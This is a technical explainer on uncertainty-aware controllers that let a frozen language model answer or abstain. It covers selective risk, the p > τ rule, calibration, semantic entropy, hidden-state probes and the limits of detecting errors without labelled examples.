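# Calibrated, uncertainty-aware controllers for frozen language models

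## Frozen models, controllers and the rule for answering or abstaining

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, given everything written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks a token, appends it, and the computation runs again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

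p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The network computes hidden states before it produces each set of probabilities. A hidden state is a long list of numbers, and there is one for each token at every layer. The last layer derives the probabilities from these hidden states.

None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is correct. A token probability measures how likely a string is as a continuation, and a correct answer usually has many wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", two strings that split the probability of one answer. Someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer therefore has to estimate the probability that it is correct from what the model computes.

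A controller is a separate component that reads signals from a language model and chooses an action for each input. The model is frozen if its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay fixed while developers build and use the controller. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, treat a controller as a map from inputs to actions, which include retrieving documents and handing the question to a stronger model. The simplest controller has only two actions, answering and abstaining. The frozen model generates a candidate answer, and the controller computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sees the answer if the score is above a threshold and "I don't know" otherwise.

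### Reasons for leaving the model unchanged

The alternative is to retrain the model until it produces "I don't know" by itself. One reason not to is that retraining can take much more computing time. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs on the answering model took 23.7 hours on one NVIDIA GB10 chip, while three runs that trained a separate answer checker took 1.9 hours. The two procedures used different amounts of data, so these times are only roughly comparable. A much smaller controller in the same experiments has only two fitted numbers and needed 500 labelled examples. However, controllers add computation whenever the model is used, since a scoring step follows every generated answer.

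A second reason is that the threshold stays adjustable. An operator can change one number to make the same model cautious in a clinic and more willing to answer in a quiz app. Retraining tends to fix the answer rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, answered nearly the same share of questions even when it was retrained with different rewards for abstaining.

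Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, but a controller that only releases or withholds answers cannot, because it does not change the weights. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention methods, cites work in which fully fine-tuned models declined too many questions and lost some general capabilities. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, eased both problems in that work. The survey also cites work in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made models behave less safely. Changed weights may also transfer less well to new data. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of judging whether a text contains the answer to a question, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B and four question-answering datasets. A fixed direction in the frozen model's hidden states lost under 3 percentage points of decision accuracy, from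 0.83, when applied to a dataset it was not fitted on. The same judgement trained into LoRA weights lost 22 points.

Freezing the model keeps its answers from improving, so a question it gets wrong either stays wrong or goes unanswered. Retraining can also increase the number of correct answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a frozen model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. A controller releases 60 of these answers, of which 54 are correct and 6 wrong. Coverage, the share of inputs that receive an answer, is 60%. Selective risk, the error rate among the released answers, is 6 out of 60, or 10%, down from 30% without the controller. The 40 withheld answers include 24 errors, but the user also loses 16 correct answers.

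El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, state the general definitions. Let f be the model and let g(x) be 1 if the system releases its output on input x and 0 if it does not. Then

coverage: Φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ

where E is the average over inputs and ℓ is the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. If the system releases nothing, selective risk has no value. Each threshold yields one pair of coverage and risk, and sweeping the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve.

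Selective risk is easy to confuse with the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer, which is 6% in the example. That share falls whenever a system answers fewer questions, even if it chooses which ones to skip at random. A controller that withheld 40 answers at random would reduce the number of wrong answers from 30 to about 18, but its selective risk would stay at about 30%.

Two systems are hard to compare unless they answer equally often. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that attempts 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These percentages don't show which model abstains better, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions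 on which it was most confident.

### When answering pays

How high should the threshold be? That depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Terven and colleagues express the comparison through a number τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

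p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)(−τ) = p − pτ − τ + pτ = p − τ

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays exactly when p is greater than τ.

With τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels between five and six correct answers. The system should answer at p = 0.90, where the expected score is +0.05, and abstain at p = 0.70, where it is −0.15. At p = 0.85, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

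The same scores, averaged over all questions, can be used to grade a whole system. The average equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ), so it is positive only if the fraction of released answers that are correct exceeds τ. In the example with 100 questions and τ = 0.85, releasing every answer gives 1 × (0.70 − 0.85) = −0.15, which is worse than the score of 0 for abstaining on every question. Using the controller gives 0.60 × (0.90 − 0.85) = +0.03.

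In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, as in most language-model benchmarks, the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

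### The rule needs a trustworthy p

The derivation assumes p is the true probability of being correct, but a controller only has an estimate. Suppose it assigns 0.90 to a group of answers of which 70% are correct. At τ = 0.85 it releases them all. The expected gain is 0.05 per answer, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point for pattern recognition that this kind of rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

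The damage can be large in practice. Terven and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B its own candidate answers to 2,000 trivia questions and computed its confidence in each from the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". They released an answer if the confidence exceeded τ, and averaged the results for τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. With the raw confidence values, the system answered 71% of the questions, 35.7% of its answers were wrong, and its average score was −0.075. They then fitted a two-parameter curve on the 500 labelled examples mentioned above, to bring the confidence values into line with how often the answers were correct. Coverage fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%, while the average score rose to +0.024. The curve left the order of the answers unchanged, so the whole gain came from better calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of correct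 answers.

This controller was well calibrated but not very useful. At τ = 0.85 it released two answers out of 2,000, both correct. The score separated correct from wrong answers too weakly to place many answers above 85%, and no rescaling could change that.

Larger commercial models also have trouble applying the rule themselves. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt for four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and ran each on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time.

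A controller with a fixed threshold only has to place each answer on the correct side of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If operators plan to move the threshold, the scores have to be accurate at every threshold they might use.

A developer who wants a certain error rate can also set the threshold without treating the score as a probability. They can sort labelled examples by score and find the cut-off at which the released answers are accurate enough. This only requires the score to rank correct answers above wrong ones. But the threshold then depends on those examples, and the score of an individual answer can't be read as its chance of being right.

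### Origins in the reject option

The idea of abstaining is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published "An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions" in December 1957 and returned to the subject in 1970 with "On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff", which describes an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

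Chow's rule is usually written in terms of losses. Rejecting an input incurs a loss of ε, and the system should answer when the expected loss of its best answer is below ε, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss is 1 − p, so the system answers when p > 1 − ε. This is the rule above with τ = 1 − ε. Setting τ to 0.85 treats an abstention as 15% as bad as a mistake.

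Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what a system can guarantee when it learns from a finite sample, in the special case where one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. For a finite set of candidates, they proved that a system can be certain of making no errors and still answer a share of inputs that approaches 100% as the training data grow. For infinite sets, even linear classifiers, they found input distributions on which a system must reject every input to guarantee zero errors.

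Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the method to deep networks, and theirs is already a controller on a frozen model: they take a trained image classifier as given and add only a rule for rejecting inputs. They doubted that people can put sensible numbers on the costs, and gave the example of an autopilot that has to hand over to its driver. So they let the user name an error rate, and a search over labelled examples finds the threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering for almost 60% of the images. (An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's top five.)

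Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, took a model trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of similar and unfamiliar questions. Their controller was a small classifier that used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. With it, the system could answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% when they thresholded the model's top probability directly. The controller was trained partly on a third set of questions, which differed from both the model's training questions and the unfamiliar test questions. When they instead used this set to retrain the question-answering model and thresholded its top probability, the system could answer 51.8% at that accuracy. This is early evidence that extra labelled data can help more when used to train a controller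 than when used to retrain the model, although the model was BERT-base, which is tiny by today's standards and could only copy answers out of a passage.

Kadavath and colleagues studied models that write their own answers, with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave a model a question and an answer it had produced, then measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true, which they call P(True). These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, these predictions still helped to tell answerable from unanswerable problems in arithmetic and code, but they were poorly calibrated there, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have been wrong for the new tasks.

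### Uncertainty and harm

Language models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to error. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for withholding an answer on any of three grounds: the question may have no answer, the model may be likely to get it wrong, or the request or response may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. It is clearer to use "abstain" when the system's answer is probably wrong and "refuse" when a correct answer would do harm.

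The p > τ rule does not account for harm. At τ = 0.85, it would release a model's working instructions for making a poison if p = 0.95, but withhold a harmless, uncertain guess at an obscure person's birthday.

The rule applies more directly to unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues distinguish between questions that nobody could answer from the given passage and questions that a particular model would get wrong. Any specific answer to the first kind is wrong, so its true p is close to zero and abstaining is correct. But p is difficult to estimate. Wen and colleagues warn that answerability is hard to capture through a model's confidence, and Luo and colleagues observed a frozen model answering confidently from texts that did not contain the answer.

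A system open to the public therefore needs a check for harm that doesn't depend on the threshold. If an operator lowers τ from 0.85 to 0.65, users should get a larger number of doubtful answers to harmless questions, but no additional dangerous answers.

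## What a controller can read from a frozen model

To apply the p > τ rule, a controller needs an estimate of p, the probability that the frozen model's answer is correct. It can base this estimate on any uncertainty signal, meaning any quantity that varies with the chance of error. Some signals require only the model's input and output text, so they work with commercial models available only through an API. Others require the probabilities of the generated tokens, which some providers withhold, or the hidden states, which usually require access to the model's weights.

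Researchers commonly use AUC to measure how well a signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated score can still have a high AUC.

### The text of the question and answer

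Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained classifiers to predict whether answers from the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it were correct. A sentence encoder turned the passage, the question and the answer into three lists of numbers, which were the classifiers' only inputs. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.80. Running such a classifier takes little compute, but training it requires many graded answers, about 75,000 in this case.

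About 98% of the answers came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, so the classifiers could compare the answer with the passage. They would have less evidence if the model answered from memory. A wrong date looks much like the right one, and the text doesn't show whether the model nearly wrote a different date.

A controller can also use a score based on the question alone, before the model generates anything. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce such a score, and *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to judge whether a model knows enough to answer a query. Scoring the question first avoids generating answers that the controller would withhold anyway. But the score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can't identify the bad attempts.

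### Token probabilities

A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the N tokens in the answer:

c = exp[(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | x, w₁…wᵢ₋₁)]

where x is the prompt. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. The averaging is there because the product shrinks with every additional token, which would make long correct answers look unreliable.

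The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the signal takes almost no extra computation if the provider returns them. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, it matched the text classifiers with an AUC of 0.80, but only when they averaged over the short answer. When they averaged over the whole output, including a longer explanation and formatting, the AUC fell to 0.64. A single low-probability token has little effect on a long average. If a sentence has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3, its score is 0.93, even if the token at 0.3 is the year the user asked for.

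*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that different wordings of an answer split its probability, so a low score can reflect doubt about the phrasing rather than the facts. Conversely, a widespread misconception can have a high probability because it appeared often in the training data.

### Stated confidence and P(True)

A controller can prompt the model for a confidence estimate. Alves and Vermeersch had gemma-2-2b-it write a probability after each answer. The model used only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and the AUC was 0.57, little better than guessing. Requesting an estimate can also change the answer. On six other question-answering datasets, the model got 60.4% of questions right when it had to add a score and 65.4% when it did not.

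*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events from news articles. The model's stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.758, but they barely changed when its forecasts became less consistent. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes generation more random, from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the share of repeated forecasts that agreed with the most common one from 66% to 30%, while average stated confidence stayed near 50%. A 32-billion-parameter version stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first, so its stated confidence is unlikely to reveal a mistake made during the reasoning.

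P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, is a continuous score that requires one additional pass over the text and access to token probabilities. In both methods, the same weights produce the answer and check it, so a model that has learned a false fact will tend to endorse answers that rely on it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, its answers should differ when it is asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) measures this variation by generating several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups. Because answers are grouped by meaning, rewording doesn't count as disagreement.

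The grouping uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. A language model, or a smaller model built for the task, judges whether one answer entails another. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes comparing each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starting a new group if none matches.

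Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" five times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". There are three groups, with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides this entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, to get a value between 0 and 1. Here the result is 0.95/1.61 = 0.59. Treating all five strings as different answers would have given the maximum of 1. The value is 0 whenever all five answers mean the same thing, whether that is Canberra or Sydney.

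This version counts the answers in each group, so it needs only text. The standard version weights the groups by the model's sequence probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models date from 2023, before long reasoning traces became common.

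The method takes a lot of compute, since ten samples mean ten more generations plus the entailment checks. It can also group answers wrongly. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need additional steps, because a model asked to rewrite a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family one time and their job the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured agreement on the answers. But errors later in a text may be harder to catch. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim had about 30% lower semantic entropy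 than the first in a run, and were almost four times as common. Plausibly, the first false claim becomes part of the text the model continues from and makes the next one more predictable.

A more basic limitation, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method cannot detect an error the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. In Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this continues, checking whether samples agree will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

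Semantic entropy shows the same weakness on questions about common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that read the model's hidden states.

### Building a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. Alves and Vermeersch built a linear probe, which is the simplest kind.

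1. The frozen model answers a large set of questions with known answers, and an automatic grader labels each answer 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. For SQuAD the grader accepted answers that contained the reference phrase or shared enough words with it.
2. The model then reads the prompt and its answer once more, and the developer saves the hidden state h of the final layer at the last token. For gemma-2-2b-it this is a list of 2,304 numbers. The last token is a natural choice because each token can only draw on those before it, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole text.
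3. Each number is standardised: zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ, where μⱼ and sⱼ are its mean and standard deviation over the training answers. This puts all 2,304 numbers on the same scale.
4. The probe multiplies each zⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function: p̂ = σ(w·z + b), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
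5. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the loss, which is −log p̂ for a correct answer and −log(1 − p̂) for a wrong one. (Alves and Vermeersch also gave correct answers a smaller weight, since they were about three times as common.) The language model's weights don't change.

For a two-number hidden state z = (1.2, −0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.4) and bias b = 0.3, the sum is 0.96 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.06, so the predicted probability is p̂ = σ(1.06) ≈ 0.74.

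An earlier layer can be a better place to read than the final one. Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers of their forecaster and got the best rankings from layers 19 to 24. Developers can choose the layer by testing on held-out examples.

Running the probe takes a few thousand multiplications per answer. Alves and Vermeersch trained it in under two minutes, after using six hours of GPU time to generate answers and extract hidden states. It separated correct from wrong answers better than any other signal they tested. However, it needs access to hidden states and enough graded answers. It also learns to predict the grader's mistakes, such as rejecting "yes" when the reference is "true".

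Tan and colleagues compared a probe with three other signals on two kinds of error. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Each range covers the eight combinations of model and dataset. Their probe is a small neural network trained on the same dataset.

| Signal | AUC, errors that vary between samples | AUC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
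| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since the samples agree on a self-consistent error. The other rows are more informative. Token probability could catch a repeated error if the model assigned it a low probability, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out, but in these tests it rarely did much better than chance. Probes also lost accuracy but remained useful.

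A second language model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors by between 0.015 and 0.08. In one test with a 72-billion-parameter second model, the best weighting ignored the first model's hidden states. With that weighting, the controller relies on a stronger model to check the answer and has to run that model as well.

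### Probes that read a whole reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. The last hidden state can only hold a compressed version of that text, so some probes combine the hidden states of many tokens. Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways to combine them. Mean pooling takes the plain average. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, and training determines which kinds of token get a high weight. Covariance pooling reduces each hidden state to two short lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages these products over the tokens. The result shows which features of the hidden states occur together. In all three methods, a linear layer and a sigmoid then produce the score.

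Probe design affected calibration much more than ranking. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, attention probes ranked forecasts about as well as covariance probes but were persistently overconfident. The selected covariance probe ranked forecasts about as well as the model's stated confidence, with an AUC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. But it gave a better estimate of p, with an average gap between score and observed accuracy of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for stated confidence.

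Probes trained on two general-purpose models also had higher AUCs than stated confidence: 0.768 compared with 0.669 on GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.783 compared with 0.691 on GLM-4.5-Air. Part of this advantage may come from a leak, because GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning, where the probe could read it. On the 423 usable traces without a draft, the probe's AUC advantage shrank to 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero.

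In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical reasoning traces from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into steps of at least 400 tokens. They took the hidden states of two layers at one token per step and fed them in order to a transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters, which outputs a probability of success after every step. During training, every step in a trace was labelled by whether the final answer was correct. A controller could use these probabilities to stop or restart an attempt before it is finished.

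### What a probe detects

A high AUC doesn't show that a probe has found a representation of truth or error. Wrong answers differ from correct ones in many ways, and a probe can use any of them. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Space* that incorrect reasoning traces are often longer and that many uncertainty measures implicitly rely on this.

To test how much cues in the text explain, Subhnil and colleagues compared a hidden-state probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or backtracked. The probe had an AUC of 0.81 at both model sizes, while the classifier reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would need a lead of 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and its lead was too small.

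They also removed the part of the probe's score that could be predicted from trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The remainder had an AUC of about 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger, so the probe picks up something beyond these five properties. Adding its score to the text features raised their AUC by 0.034 to 0.041, which also suggests a real but modest contribution.

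If long traces fail more often, length is a legitimate reason for a controller to withhold an answer. But a developer who can get most of the benefit by counting sentences may not need hidden states, and the length signal can disappear if a new prompt makes all answers longer.

The forecasting results raise a similar doubt. Probes that read only up to the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUC of about 0.76. The hidden states there are identical for every attempt at a question, so the probes' scores can only reflect the question. They might detect whether the supplied news articles contain the answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not.

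To find out which errors a trace probe misses, Subhnil and colleagues generated repeated continuations from several points in each wrong trace and checked how many reached the correct answer. This let them separate traces on problems that were beyond the model from the start, traces that one step made unrecoverable, and traces in which the model could still have succeeded at every point they checked. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model accepted as correct 80% of the first kind, 81% of the second and 47% of the third. It therefore missed more of the failures that a retry from the end of the trace would not repair.

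A low score also does not indicate what went wrong. A second probe read the same hidden states but was trained partly on the success rates of the continuations. The first probe scored a trace ruined by one step higher than a recoverable trace 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes differed in several respects besides their labels, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Probes were also poor at finding the step that ruined a trace. At 4 billion parameters, no single probe beat a rule that guessed a late step based only on the trace's length.

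### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model's answers can vary because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has several readings (aleatoric uncertainty). Aleatoric uncertainty also includes other variation inherent in the data, such as conflicting labels. More training or a useful document can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the model has every relevant fact. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model with the necessary knowledge can still produce several valid responses to an ambiguous question.

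If half the sampled answers to "What is the capital of Georgia?" are Tbilisi and half are Atlanta, semantic entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. It would be the same if the model were guessing evenly between those two cities as the birthplace of an obscure poet. But for the first question the system should ask whether the user means the country or the US state, while for the second it should look up the poet, pass the question on, or abstain. Retrieval could make the first case worse, because a document about one Georgia would lead to a confident answer that may be about the wrong place.

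*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates the two by generating clarified versions of the question and measuring how much the answers differ between versions. This can be calculated as the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy within each version. "The country of Georgia" always gives Tbilisi and "the state of Georgia" always gives Atlanta, so the entropy within each version is 0 and the total entropy of 0.69 is all due to ambiguity. Rewording the question about the poet leaves the answers evenly split in every version, so the entropy within each version is 0.69 and none of the total is due to ambiguity. The method needs answers to several versions of every question, which is a problem where users expect quick replies, as *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) points out for medical question answering.

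A signal can fail if it ignores the distinction between ambiguity and missing knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that measures based on agreement are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if there is no ambiguity. In the paper's own experiments, the performance of these measures fell almost to chance on ambiguous questions. The paper also finds that an estimate of ambiguity helps predict errors, even on datasets of unambiguous questions, so a controller can use it as an additional input. Ambiguity and missing knowledge probably cannot be separated cleanly. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* treats ambiguity as negligible in its datasets but acknowledges that some may remain and that the two are difficult to disentangle.

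Braun and colleagues use the hidden states of a single reasoning trace to try to identify why a model is uncertain. They distinguish four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They calculate a direction in the hidden states for each kind, using words that express it and words that express certainty, without any graded answers. Projecting a token's hidden state onto the four directions shows which kind of doubt it expresses most strongly. They combine this with the entropy of the next-token probabilities into one score. The score predicted errors better than established methods on three reasoning models and four benchmarks, including when they controlled for length. That comparison tested only the combined score, so it doesn't establish that the four categories would lead a controller to the right action.

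When a model lacks knowledge, what the controller should do also depends on whether more reasoning would help. Sarfati and colleagues made their 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer before reasoning and measured how widely its probability was spread over the eight likeliest answers. In the third of questions with the least spread, reasoning raised accuracy only from 54% to 56%, so the system might as well answer at once. Accuracy rose from 35% to 39% in the middle third and from 9% to 13% in the third with the most spread, where the supplied articles rarely contained the answer. They suggest retrieving more documents for this last group but did not test it.

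### Detecting errors without labelled errors

Semantic entropy and token probabilities can be used without graded answers, but probes need thousands of them. Correct statements are easier to collect, and Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study in an idealised setting whether a detector could learn from those alone.

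The setting has a list of possible worlds, each represented by the set of statements that would be true in it. One of them, K, is the real world, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether any particular statement is in G. After each statement it receives, it guesses whether G contains anything false, and it succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

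A detector can provably succeed exactly when it could work out from the same examples which candidate world is the real one. If a candidate lacks some true statement, that statement will eventually appear and rule it out. The difficulty is with candidates that contain all the true statements and some false ones, because they fit every example the detector will ever see.

A small case shows how detection can fail. Let the statements be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The possible worlds are all finite sets of them plus the set of all of them, and the model can output any number. An opponent shows the detector the number 1 again and again. If the real world is {1}, the model makes errors, so the detector must eventually guess "errors". The opponent then adds the number 2 and repeats both until the detector guesses "errors" again, then adds 3, and continues in this way. In the end every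 number has appeared, so the real world is the set of all numbers and the model makes no errors. Yet the detector has guessed "errors" infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. That illustration is mistaken, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown eventually identifies the real world. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

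Labelled errors remove the obstacle, because a detector that receives every statement with a label of true or false can check whether each false one is in G and report errors as soon as one is. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable list of worlds.

The theorem is about whether a model ever produces a false statement, and current language models almost certainly do. A controller has to judge individual answers and may be wrong some of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful signals that need no labels, such as semantic entropy. The positive half also doesn't give the number of labelled errors a detector needs. The theorem does identify a real weakness of learning from correct text alone, since such text doesn't show the boundary between true and false statements. A probe trained on graded answers gets that information from the incorrect answers.

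## What calibration means and how a score is calibrated

A developer has to convert a probe output of 0.8 or a semantic entropy of 0.59 into a probability before using it as the p in the p > τ rule. This means using graded answers to work out how often answers with that value are correct. Researchers call this calibration, but they also use the word for two ways of setting a threshold, neither of which turns a score into a probability.

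### Three uses of the word

A score is calibrated as a probability if, among all answers with score s, a fraction s is correct:

P(correct | score = s) = s

Developers also use "calibrating a threshold" to mean setting it at a chosen quantile of the scores. To release half of all answers, they collect scores for some example inputs and use the median as the threshold. This sets coverage without using graded answers, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

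Calibration can also mean using graded answers to find the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate of released answers below a target. Some methods come with a proof that the limit will hold for new inputs. If a developer squared every score, the quantile threshold and the error-limited threshold would both change to match, and the controller would release the same answers as before. But a score of 0.81 would become 0.66, and at most one of these numbers can be the probability that the answer is right.

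A score can be well calibrated and still not allow any useful threshold. Shen (2026, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*) had eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters state their confidence in each answer. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 75% of a set of school science questions correctly. After rescaling, its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on average. But the scores hardly separated right from wrong answers (AUC 0.554), and Shen found no threshold that would reliably keep the error rate below 20%.

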